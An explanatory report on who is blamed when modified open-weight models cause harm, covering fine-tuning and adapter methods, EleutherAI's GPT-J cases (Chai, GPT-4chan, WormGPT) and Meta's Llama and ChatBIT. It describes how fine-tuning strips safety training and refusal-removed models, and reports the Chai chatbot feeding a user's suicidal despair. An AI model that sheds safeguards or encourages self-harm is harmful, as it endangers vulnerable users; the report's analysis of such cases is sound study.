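# Who is blamed when a modified open-weight AI model does harm, and what this does to the incentive to make base models safe

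## What is a derivative model, and who can be blamed for one?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China all publish such models. Programmers modify them to make new versions, such as a chatbot that speaks better Swahili, an image generator that uses one illustrator's style, or a model that no longer refuses anything. Some modified versions do harm, and people may then blame the company that trained the original, whoever modified it, the firm that offered it to the public, or the website that hosted the file. Companies that expect to be blamed have a reason to take care, so who gets blamed also affects how safe the original models are likely to be.

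### What a developer publishes

A language model is a large mathematical function that converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of matrix multiplication, and produces a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The weights are the numbers in those matrices, and a typical chatbot has billions of them. During training, the developer's software repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the predictions are good. Further training on example conversations makes the model helpful and teaches it to refuse some requests. Everything the model learns, including what to refuse, is stored in the weights. A developer can also supply separate filters that screen inputs and outputs, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model on their own machine can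 switch them off.

Publishing the weights means putting this file on the internet, normally with a licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from full open source, which would also mean sharing the training data and code. Few large developers go that far. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. So someone who downloads a model can change how it behaves without being able to find out how it came to behave that way.

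The base developer is the organisation that trains and releases a model, and the base model is the model it publishes. Engineers often use "base" only for a raw model that has had no chat or safety training. Here it also covers finished chat versions, because people modify those too and they are the ones with safeguards that can be removed.

### How people make derivatives

A derivative is a model that someone makes by altering a base model, and the person or firm that alters it is the fine-tuner. In full fine-tuning, the fine-tuner continues training the base model on new examples, which can change any of its weights. The result is a complete new file, as large as the original.

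An adapter is much cheaper. The best-known type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. If W is one of the model's matrices, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. W has about 16.8 million numbers in it. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together have 131,072, which is under 1% as many, and those are the only numbers the fine-tuner has to train and share.

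An adapter does nothing by itself, and it usually works with one particular base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked a random sample of 80 public adapters from two model families against the base model it had specified. Only six passed, mostly because the others belonged with a different base. This matters for blame because when an adapter makes an image generator produce something vile, neither the small file the adapter's author published nor the model the base developer published did so alone.

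Merging requires no training. Someone averages the weights of two models with the same architecture, in the simplest case as W = (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂, where α is the second model's share. The merged model has two parent models, often made by developers who don't know each other. People also edit weights directly, or quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine.

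Distillation is the awkward case, because the developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs without copying its weights. A distilled model is a derivative of the model its developer started from, and resembles the model it imitates only in behaviour. The documentation for one small Nvidia model, for example, names DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as its base. DeepSeek made that base by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1, so the Nvidia model combines work from three companies. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, found a research benchmark that listed a different parent for the Nvidia model, and thinks the benchmark is wrong.

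### How many there are

Most of this sharing happens through model hubs, sites that host models for download. Civitai is a well-known hub for image generation. Hugging Face is the largest general one, and its *Models* page showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year.

There is no agreed count of derivatives. For Alibaba's Qwen family, the most popular foundation, Hugging Face counted 151,448 in its August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 more added each day. By the end of November the figure had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Alibaba itself put the number at more than 300,000 in a statement that Fortune (2026) reported in August. The totals probably differ partly because sources count derivatives differently. In March, Hugging Face (2026) put the Qwen family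 at over 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model whose uploader had tagged it "Qwen".

Hardly anyone uses most of these files. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reports from the August survey that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That still leaves some 44,000 models in real use, and even a model with few downloads can reach many people, since a company needs to download it only once to serve it to a million users. The site also reports that most of the very large open models (over 100 billion parameters) that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, so the chain of responsibility regularly crosses a border.

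### From base developer to user

In an invented example, a company called Fernhill trains a chat model, Fern-8B, and publishes the weights. Fern has had safety training and tells people who ask about mixing medicines to call a pharmacist. A freelance programmer finds Fern a bit stiff, trains it further on a few thousand warm, chatty conversations, and uploads the result to a hub as NightOwl-8B. None of those conversations mentions drugs, but the extra training still makes the model less cautious. This is a known effect, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary, harmless datasets can degrade a model's safeguards. A start-up then downloads NightOwl and builds it into a companionship app called Tandem. The start-up is the deployer, the party that offers a model to users in an app or service. One night a user asks Tandem whether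 it is all right to take sleeping pills after wine, gets a confident but wrong answer, and ends up in hospital.

Nobody in this story meant any harm, and nearly everybody could have done something.

| Party | What it controls | What it can still change after release |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer (Fernhill) | Training data, safety training, tests, licence, the decision to publish | Its own download page and its next version; no copy that someone already has |
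| Fine-tuner (the freelancer) | The new training examples, any re-testing, the derivative's name and description | Its own upload and later versions |
| Model hub | Listing rules, warning labels, limits on who may download | Whether the file stays up on that site |
| Deployer (Tandem) | Choice of model, standing instructions, filters, age checks, monitoring | Almost everything inside its own service, including the model |
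| User | The questions, and how far to trust the answers | Their own use of the app |

One person can hold more than one of these roles. Someone who runs NightOwl on a laptop is both deployer and user. Some deployers have little or no public identity. Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports that the security firms SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of open models running on other people's computers, outside the controls of the large platforms. Fine-tuners are often individuals too. By Hugging Face's figures, independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025.

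A company that keeps its weights private occupies several rows of that table by itself. It can watch how people use the model, ban abusers, patch a fault for everyone overnight, or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI has also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which was getting over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but every existing copy would have kept working.

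Taking down the original does not achieve much. When Ritch needed MPT-7B, an older open model, the developer's copy had gone from Hugging Face, so Ritch used a copy that somebody else had uploaded. A corrected version helps only those who switch to it. Developers can also set licence terms, but Özcan and colleagues consider these hard to enforce. Most of a base developer's power therefore lies before release. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, used some of that power with its GLM-5.3 model by having vetted security partners test it first, then offering online access, and releasing the weights last.

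### The argument from reputation

People often argue that companies will make AI reasonably safe even where no law compels them. In this account, when a firm sells access to a model that does something alarming, users or journalists notice and connect it with the firm. Customers leave, business partners hesitate, good recruits go elsewhere, and politicians become less friendly. The firm can foresee this, so even if it isn't public-spirited, it spends money beforehand to make such failures rarer.

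Any link in that chain can break. Some failures stay hidden, and some customers prefer a less cautious model. For open-weight models, the obvious weak point is whether people connect a failure with the base developer. The public hears that Tandem gave somebody dangerous advice. A diligent reporter might trace the advice to NightOwl, but Fernhill may not be mentioned at all. The attribution share is the fraction of the reputational loss that reaches the base developer. If it is close to zero, Fernhill would pay the whole cost of making Fern's caution survive further training and get almost no protection for its reputation. Meanwhile, the freelancer can open a new account, and Tandem can relaunch under another name.

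I would not treat that worry as settled for a firm in Fernhill's position, because a derivative sometimes keeps the base model's name.

*(Correction: the paragraph just above came out garbled. It should read: "That worry is not settled, because base models do not always lose their names.")*

In late October, four of the thirty models on Hugging Face's trending page were advertised as having had their refusals removed. All four still had "Qwen" or "DeepSeek" in their titles, so a journalist who found one would know which company to contact.

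The programmers and firms who decide which models to build on are the people whose opinions matter most to a base developer, and they may be better informed than Tandem's users because they know what they are downloading. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both, so many of them have an alternative if a base model gets a bad reputation. In the same survey, 26% listed security, privacy or compliance among their difficulties with open models. That answer covers data leaks and audit paperwork as well as dangerous advice, so it is weak evidence that developers would drop Fern over something NightOwl did.

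Blame is also useful only if it depends on how much effort the developer made. Suppose the press condemned Fernhill just as harshly whether or not it had tried to make Fern's safeguards durable. Fernhill would then have a reason to stop publishing weights, or to keep its name off them, but no reason to do the safety work.

### Blame, liability and reputation

When people ask who is responsible, they tend to conflate moral blame, legal liability and reputational loss. Moral blame is a judgement that someone acted wrongly, and it depends on what they could have foreseen and prevented. Legal liability is an obligation that a court or regulator can enforce, such as paying damages or withdrawing a product, and it depends on the statutes and contracts in force. Reputational loss is a change in how other people treat a firm. It can happen without fault or a lawsuit if enough people associate the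 firm with something bad.

They often occur separately. Fernhill might have tested Fern carefully and owe no compensation, yet still lose a hospital contract because a newspaper named it. Or it might have known that a few hours of training on harmless data would remove Fern's safeguards, published the model anyway, and lost nothing because nobody traced the app back to it. In the second case, Fernhill would deserve considerable blame but have no reputational incentive to make Fern safer.

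Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, in several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm. In 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had already listed a lack of clear accountability mechanisms among the possible risks of open models.

### Four questions for any case

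Real incidents are messier than Fernhill's, and it is easy to read into them whatever one already believes about open models. Four questions keep the discussion tied to things one can check:

1. Whom did press coverage and official action name?
2. What did critics or officials demand of each party?
3. What did each party change afterwards?
4. Can anyone measure a cost to it, such as lost customers, partners, staff or funding?

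The fourth question is the hardest to answer. Private companies seldom publish the relevant figures, and a popular model may keep gaining users through a scandal that would have driven users away from a less popular one. A change of policy is only indirect evidence of reputational damage, because the firm may have acted on legal advice, responded to upset staff, or already planned the change. For the sleeping-pill case, the answers might be (1) Tandem, (2) an apology and a medical filter, (3) Tandem switched to another model, and (4) Fern's downloads rose that month, as they had every month before.

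## Who was blamed for harm from models built on GPT-J?

In 2022 and 2023, three models built on GPT-J, an open-weight model published in 2021 by a volunteer group called EleutherAI, made the news for doing harm. Bots running the first filled a message board with hate speech, a user of a companionship app that ran on the second took his own life, and criminals bought the third to write scam emails.

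### EleutherAI and its model

EleutherAI, which released GPT-J, says it began in July 2020, when three programmers opened a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's private language model. GPT-J has about six billion parameters and no safety training. It continues whatever text it is given, so the start of a racist rant will probably produce more of the rant. EleutherAI warned on the model's download page that GPT-J was not a product in itself and was "not intended for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation", but the Apache 2.0 licence let anyone use it commercially.

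People worried about misuse from the start, and InfoQ (2021) reported that Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, had responded on the group's blog. The post argued that safety researchers without much money needed a large model to study, and that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was futile because OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had already shown how simple such a model was to build. The group estimated that more than 99% of the damage was done the moment that paper came out. It also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do. EleutherAI therefore cannot claim that it failed to foresee misuse, and its defence is that withholding GPT-J would have prevented very little.

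### The Chai case

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be*, an interview with the widow of a man it called Pierre. He was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children, who had become deeply anxious about climate change and withdrawn from his family. For the last six weeks of his life he talked morning and evening with Eliza, a chatbot persona in the app Chai. According to the reporter, who had read the conversations, Eliza almost always agreed with Pierre and seemed to feed his fears. It expressed attachment to him and did not discourage him when he spoke of suicide.

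His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that his psychiatrist agreed. Nobody can be sure, since he had also been through a bad period a year earlier, before he used the app. His wife had urged him then to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him.

Other reporters then tested the app. The Flemish paper De Standaard found that the same technology could encourage suicide, and Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reports that the app gave dangerous answers with very little prompting. Chai, which claimed five million users, added a message that directed users to a helpline when they brought up suicide. The company sent Vice a picture of the new message working, but when Vice tested the app, it still gave harmful answers to explicit requests.

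One of Chai's co-founders then told Vice that "it wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model for this tragic story," because Chai itself had done all the work of making the chatbot more emotional, fun and engaging. Chai had fine-tuned GPT-J several times, partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model towards the replies that people prefer. Chai would have found it hard to disown a model it had advertised as its own a week earlier, but the statement still ran against its interest, which makes it more believable.

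The statement is also mostly right. GPT-J did not tend to refer people in distress to a helpline, and if it had, Chai's training might well have removed that tendency. Chai knew it was running a companionship app for millions of people, and how quickly it added the helpline message suggests that it could have done so before anyone died. But the statement omits that a start-up with few staff might have inherited some cautious behaviour from a safer base model without extra work.

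### Where the coverage put the blame

The Belgian state secretary for digitalisation, Mathieu Michel, called for a clear definition of who was responsible and said that content publishers must not shirk their own responsibilities. Chai is the closest fit for "content publisher" in this case. The AI Incident Database entry *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot* lists only Chai, as both developer and deployer. Wikipedia's account also names Chai and does not mention EleutherAI.

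The press was less clear about whose model was involved. None of the seven news headlines collected in the database entry names Chai or EleutherAI. The only company's product they name is ChatGPT, which had nothing to do with the case. It appears in The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023). The article correctly identifies the model as EleutherAI's GPT-J, but then quotes Michel on the dangers of ChatGPT and adds that OpenAI admits ChatGPT can give harmful answers. La Libre had earlier introduced Eliza as a chatbot "using ChatGPT technology". An automatically written entry in a monitor run by the OECD, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice for Climate*, describes Eliza as running on GPT-J in one paragraph and as "ChatGPT-based" in another.

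A few people did assign some responsibility to EleutherAI, but their remarks did not grow into a campaign. The news article *Grieving Widow Blames AI Chatbot for Husband’s Suicide* said that EleutherAI had "created the app's bots", which overstates its role. A commenter on a web forum wrote that the group should feel accountable and explain publicly whether its releases did more good than harm.

Reporters and officials named Chai and wanted safeguards, and the company added one. It is unknown whether Chai lost users, because the single figure of five million isn't enough to show a trend. There is little to report about EleutherAI beyond some mentions in the body of articles.

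### GPT-4chan

The year before, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber, had trained GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for racism and conspiracy theories. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted on the same board. The bots wrote some 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of everything posted there, according to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022). Kilcher then announced the project in a video and uploaded the model to Hugging Face for anyone to download.

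Kilcher was known to be behind GPT-4chan. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher in Adelaide, wrote that no ethics board would have approved the experiment. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated an open letter headed "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan", and by early July 360 people had signed it, including some of the field's best-known researchers. The signatories objected to Kilcher's decision to let the model post, though they accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic text. They did not mention GPT-J or EleutherAI.

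Kilcher defended GPT-4chan in KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the model's Hugging Face page. He challenged his critics to name a harm that it made possible and that freely available models such as GPT-J did not. If he was right, GPT-J was about as dangerous as GPT-4chan, and GPT-J's developer, EleutherAI, deserved a share of the criticism, but nobody in the thread drew that conclusion. The best reply, in The Gradient (2022), is that although someone could build a hate-speech bot from GPT-J, Kilcher had already done much of the work for them.

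In Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), the complex-systems student Kathryn Cramer observed that GPT-3's guardrails would have blocked such a bot, so Kilcher had to use GPT-J. This is a good causal argument about the base developer, because OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3, while EleutherAI had given up control of GPT-J by publishing it. Yet Cramer too put the blame on Kilcher, saying he had "essentially invented a hate speech machine".

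Hugging Face also came under pressure. Kilcher had contacted the site before the release, and one of its employees later said that it probably should have asked him to wait until it had better controls. At first it kept the model up, as long as the page carried warnings and visitors could not try the model in their browsers. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, thought researchers could learn from it, though he called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". Within days, as complaints mounted, the company added a feature that restricted who could download a model, applied it to GPT-4chan, and then disabled access completely. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and a user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

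Critics blamed both Kilcher and Hugging Face, and demanded something like an apology from Kilcher and restrictions from Hugging Face. Oakden-Rayner went further and wanted Hugging Face to review the ethics of the models it hosted, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. Hugging Face changed its software. Kilcher conceded almost nothing, and The Gradient noted that the video had become the fifth most watched on his channel, so the scandal may have helped him with his own audience.

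Later write-ups further obscured EleutherAI's role. The scholarly article *Automated Trolling* describes the base model only as a language model that Kilcher took from Hugging Face. In the AI Incident Database entry *YouTuber Built, Made Publicly Available, and Released Model Trained on Toxic 4chan*, the editors list Kilcher as developer and deployer and attribute GPT-J to OpenAI rather than EleutherAI.

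### WormGPT

WormGPT was a criminal product, so blame was simpler to assign. Its seller advertised it on a hacking forum in 2023 as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff", with licences priced at €500 to €5,000. Krebs on Security (2023) traced it to a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal, who said that about 200 customers had paid and that the service had used GPT-J since its launch. Both claims rest on his word alone, and he would not discuss where his models came from.

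The reporter named the programmer and contrasted WormGPT with the safety measures of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, without mentioning EleutherAI. Nodar (2023), in *WormGPT, an "ethics-free" text generator*, did discuss what such tools are built on, but said only that criminals could freely adapt those with "older, open-source foundations". That criticism applies to a whole category and harms no particular developer much. After the publicity, the programmer blocked some topics, such as ransomware, and shut the service down before the end of the year. He is the only person in the three cases who clearly lost a business through exposure.

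### Did EleutherAI escape because few people had heard of it?

The obvious explanation for this is that EleutherAI was a non-profit research group with no product that ordinary people used. It had no customers to lose and no share price, and few readers would have recognized its name in a headline.

The mistakes in the coverage support this. Writers who got a model's origin wrong attributed it to OpenAI, the most famous company in the field, as happened with both Chai and GPT-4chan. People seem to attach an incident to a name they already know, even when the correct name is in the same article. Later coverage of the WormGPT label is a further hint. Other criminals reused the label for tools running on commercial companies' models, and the headline of TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025) names both models, whereas GPT-J rarely appeared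 in headlines.

But other explanations fit just as well. In each case, somebody downstream had deliberately produced the behaviour that people objected to, and reporters could find and question that person, so they had little reason to look for the supplier. EleutherAI had also never promised that GPT-J was safe. It had said the opposite on the download page, so nobody could accuse it of safeguards that failed. A base developer that advertises its safety training is more exposed, because a journalist can show that the training was removed. If the lack of a promise is the true explanation, then unfortunately a developer could protect its reputation by promising nothing.

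EleutherAI was the base developer in all of these cases, and each time it was obscure, non-commercial and frank about the lack of safeguards, so we can't tell which of those facts affected who was blamed. The sample also leaves out incidents, however serious, in which nobody identified GPT-J as the base model, as could happen if the fine-tuner was anonymous.

It is also unclear whether more blame would have changed EleutherAI's behaviour. The group depended on the good opinion of researchers and funders, and there is no sign that it lost this. In the autumn of 2023 its executive director, Biderman, addressed a US Senate forum on AI. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she told the senators that developers cannot know in advance what uses will be acceptable, and that they can often help deployers most by giving them full information about the model. She asked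 for more public money for open research and mentioned the group's grant of time on the government's largest supercomputer. She complained that the threat of copyright claims over training data had made openness a liability for developers, but she did not mention Chai, GPT-4chan or WormGPT.

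## Why was Meta blamed for what others did with Llama?

Meta was much better known than EleutherAI. It owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and it had a long history of trouble with Congress when it released its first LLaMA language model in February 2023. Other people modified LLaMA and its successors much as they had modified GPT-J, but this time politicians and reporters blamed the base developer.

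### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta let only researchers who applied and were approved download the weights of the first LLaMA. Somebody soon posted them on 4chan and on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*. From then on, anyone could download a model with up to 65 billion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-J. Like GPT-J, it was a raw model with no safety training.

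On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They did not think a leak excused the company. They argued that Meta should have known the weights would spread, and that it appeared to have released them without any meaningful risk assessment. They also pointed out that Meta called the release a leak while its chief AI scientist called open models key to its commercial success.

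The senators' most concrete complaint was that LLaMA failed to refuse harmful requests. It wrote a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT would not write, and it gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The senators gave less evidence of actual harm. They mentioned people using LLaMA to write profiles and automate chats on the dating app Tinder. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and then withdrew, the senators wrote, because of its incorrect and troubling answers. The headline of the article they cited for this also gives rising costs as a reason. Beyond these examples, they relied on how easy it was to imagine spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model.

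Stanford is famous too, and its researchers were easy to reach, but the senators still held Alpaca's failure against Meta. Their letter was about Meta anyway, so this only weakly suggests that a well-known base developer can be blamed even when the fine-tuner is easy to reach.

The letter ended with nine questions, which Meta had nine days to answer. The senators wanted to know how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, whether it was tracking how people repurposed LLaMA, and whether it had considered keeping the weights and offering online access instead. They also asked what it had done during and after training to ensure that nobody could abuse the model after release. Taken literally, that would require tamper resistance, which no developer could have provided in 2023. But a company could have largely satisfied the senators by training its model to refuse some requests, testing it, and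 publishing documentation as detailed as OpenAI's. The senators accepted that open models were good for research and competition, so their criticism depended on how much effort Meta had made to prevent abuse.

### Meta's answer

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter when VentureBeat asked, but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". In the same coverage, excerpted on the R Street Institute's website as *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" and an example of the politics of intimidation.

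The senators' letter did not stop Meta from releasing model weights. Later that month VentureBeat covered reports that the company was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the letter. This time anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, and all but the largest companies could build products on them for free.

Llama 2 was also more cautious. Alongside the raw models, Meta published chat versions with so much safety training that users soon complained about refusals of harmless requests. The senators had asked for this sort of change, but they probably had little influence on it, because Meta had started training Llama 2 in January, before the leak, and businesses were unlikely to want a chat model that produced antisemitic remarks on request.

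### ChatBIT

The more damaging story came from China. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), published by Reuters on 1 November 2024, described a paper by six researchers who had fine-tuned a Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. Some worked at two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The others were at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. They intended ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions to help with operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command.

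The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of word fragments most such models are trained on, and doubted that they had achieved much. The comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training. Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning Llama on about 52,000 examples.

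Pineau's doubts about the result are better supported. The evidence for ChatBIT's performance is thin, although Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, thought the model performed impressively. The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot that academics had built from Llama, using standard scores that mostly measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but an encyclopaedia could have supplied the same answer. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

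It isn't certain which Llama the ChatBIT researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but date it to February 2023, when only the first LLaMA existed. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, also gives Llama 2, whereas The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* gives only Llama-13B. Cheung writes that the model belongs to Llama 2 but cites the first LLaMA's research paper and its training corpus of one trillion word fragments. Those details fit the older model better. If the researchers did use the first LLaMA, they may well have got their copy through the leak, and they started from a model that Meta had never offered to the public.

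ChatBIT was one of several cases. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence conglomerate, used Llama 2 to help train a system that chooses how to jam enemy radar. Cheung reports that in their simulation it raised the scores for jamming strategies by roughly 25% to 31%. Police in the city of Yueqing were studying Llama-based tools for summarising reports and deciding which incidents to respond to first. All of this was research, but it came from several institutions, so Meta could not dismiss it as a single unusual paper.

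Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta's terms did prohibit military uses, but the weights were already public, and Cheung called the terms "paper tigers". Meta also pointed to China's heavy investment in AI and to the many other open models available. EleutherAI had made a similar argument for releasing GPT-J, but the argument was stronger in 2024, when a military laboratory in Beijing could have downloaded Qwen instead.

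Better safeguards would not have prevented ChatBIT, because a sensible chat model does not refuse to describe an American laboratory or explain a military term. Meta could have trained Llama to refuse every question about armed forces, but that would have annoyed many historians and journalists, and the researchers could have trained the refusals away. To keep the PLA from using Llama, Meta would have had to withhold the weights and make sure nobody leaked them.

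### Why Meta's name was in the headlines

The headlines of the Reuters report and the articles from Cheung and The Decoder all name Meta, whereas none of the Belgian headlines about Chai had named EleutherAI. This is surely partly because readers know Meta, and a story about a famous American company is easier to sell than one about an unfamiliar Chinese institute.

Reporters could also easily trace ChatBIT to Llama. Its name doesn't mention Llama, but its makers identified the base model in their paper, as academics normally do. Other fine-tuners advertised the connection by naming their models Alpaca and Vicuna, after relatives of the llama. Criminals such as the seller of WormGPT don't normally disclose which model they started from.

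It also mattered that the user was a foreign military. The US government was then finalising rules to limit American investment in Chinese AI, and the PLA's use of an American model was directly relevant to that debate. If the researchers had used Qwen, a Chinese model, there would have been no American company to question.

Finally, the fine-tuners were out of reach. Reuters named two of them, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, but neither they, their institutes nor China's defence ministry replied to the reporters, and a US senator cannot make a researcher in Beijing testify. In the GPT-J cases, critics could put their complaints to Yannic Kilcher or to Chai, but here the nearest party that would respond was Meta.

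These explanations are hard to separate because the Meta and EleutherAI cases differed both in how famous the developer was and in how easy the fine-tuners were to reach. Alpaca is the best evidence that fame has some effect on its own.

### Llama in US national security

On Monday 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US national security agencies could use Llama. Fortune (2024) noted that Llama's licence was supposed to rule out military applications, and *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes the decision as "a major change in its policy". ChatBIT may have affected when Meta made the announcement, or how it worded it, but probably not the decision itself. Meta was relying on partnerships with government contractors, which take more than three days to arrange, and Anthropic opened its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies at about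 the same time.

The matter returned to the Senate on 9 April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified before a judiciary subcommittee. Her main charge, as Lima-Strong (2025) summarises it in *Transcript*, was that Facebook had put national security at risk in pursuit of business in China. Hawley chaired the hearing and Blumenthal took part, so Meta again faced both senators who wrote the 2023 letter.

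Llama came up as supporting evidence. Wynn-Williams testified that Meta employees had briefed Chinese officials on AI and that one could draw "a straight line" from those briefings to China's military models. Roll Call took this as a reference to ChatBIT in *Whistleblower* (2025). According to CBS News, she also alleged that Llama had helped DeepSeek. Meta rejected her testimony.

The alleged link between Meta's briefings and the fine-tuned Llama models is not convincing. Wynn-Williams had left the company in 2017, six years before the first LLaMA, and nobody needed a briefing from Meta to download a public file and fine-tune it with published methods. The DeepSeek allegation is harder to judge, because DeepSeek had released models built on Llama that January but had distilled them from its own R1.

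In a letter the next day, Hawley asked Zuckerberg to testify about Meta's foreign relations and what it had told Congress (Senator Hawley's office, 2025). In 2023 the senators had asked about risk assessments and refusals, which a developer can improve. Now the criticism was about Meta's loyalty and honesty, and more safety training would not have answered it.

### What Meta released next

| Date | Model | Who could get the weights |
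|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers, then everyone after the leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone who accepted the licence |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Anyone who accepted the licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Anyone who accepted the licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
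| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Nobody outside Meta at launch |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody outside Meta |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone who accepted a new, stricter licence |

Meta published Llama 4 five months after the ChatBIT story and four days before the hearing. It departed from open release in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) described as primarily an in-house tool, though Meta hoped to open later versions. In August, Meta released a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Meta would not say whether it would also open version 1.3.

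Some of the reasons Meta has given for holding models back concern safety. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In October 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). "Security" could refer to dangerous derivatives, but it could equally refer to hackers or to competitors copying the model. Neither statement mentions ChatBIT or any other derivative.

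Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) comes closer, though only in general terms. Meta says that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that the model had additional safety training for that reason.

### Did the scrutiny cost Meta anything?

The letter, the headlines and the hearing caused Meta some trouble, because executives had to answer reporters and senators, and a chief executive does not want invitations like Hawley's. Meta's later decision to close its best models could be read as a response. But there is no sign that Meta lost customers or partners over Llama, and the US government began using the model in the same week that the PLA's use of it made the news. Two years later, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were all offering the weights of Muse Spark Open for download.

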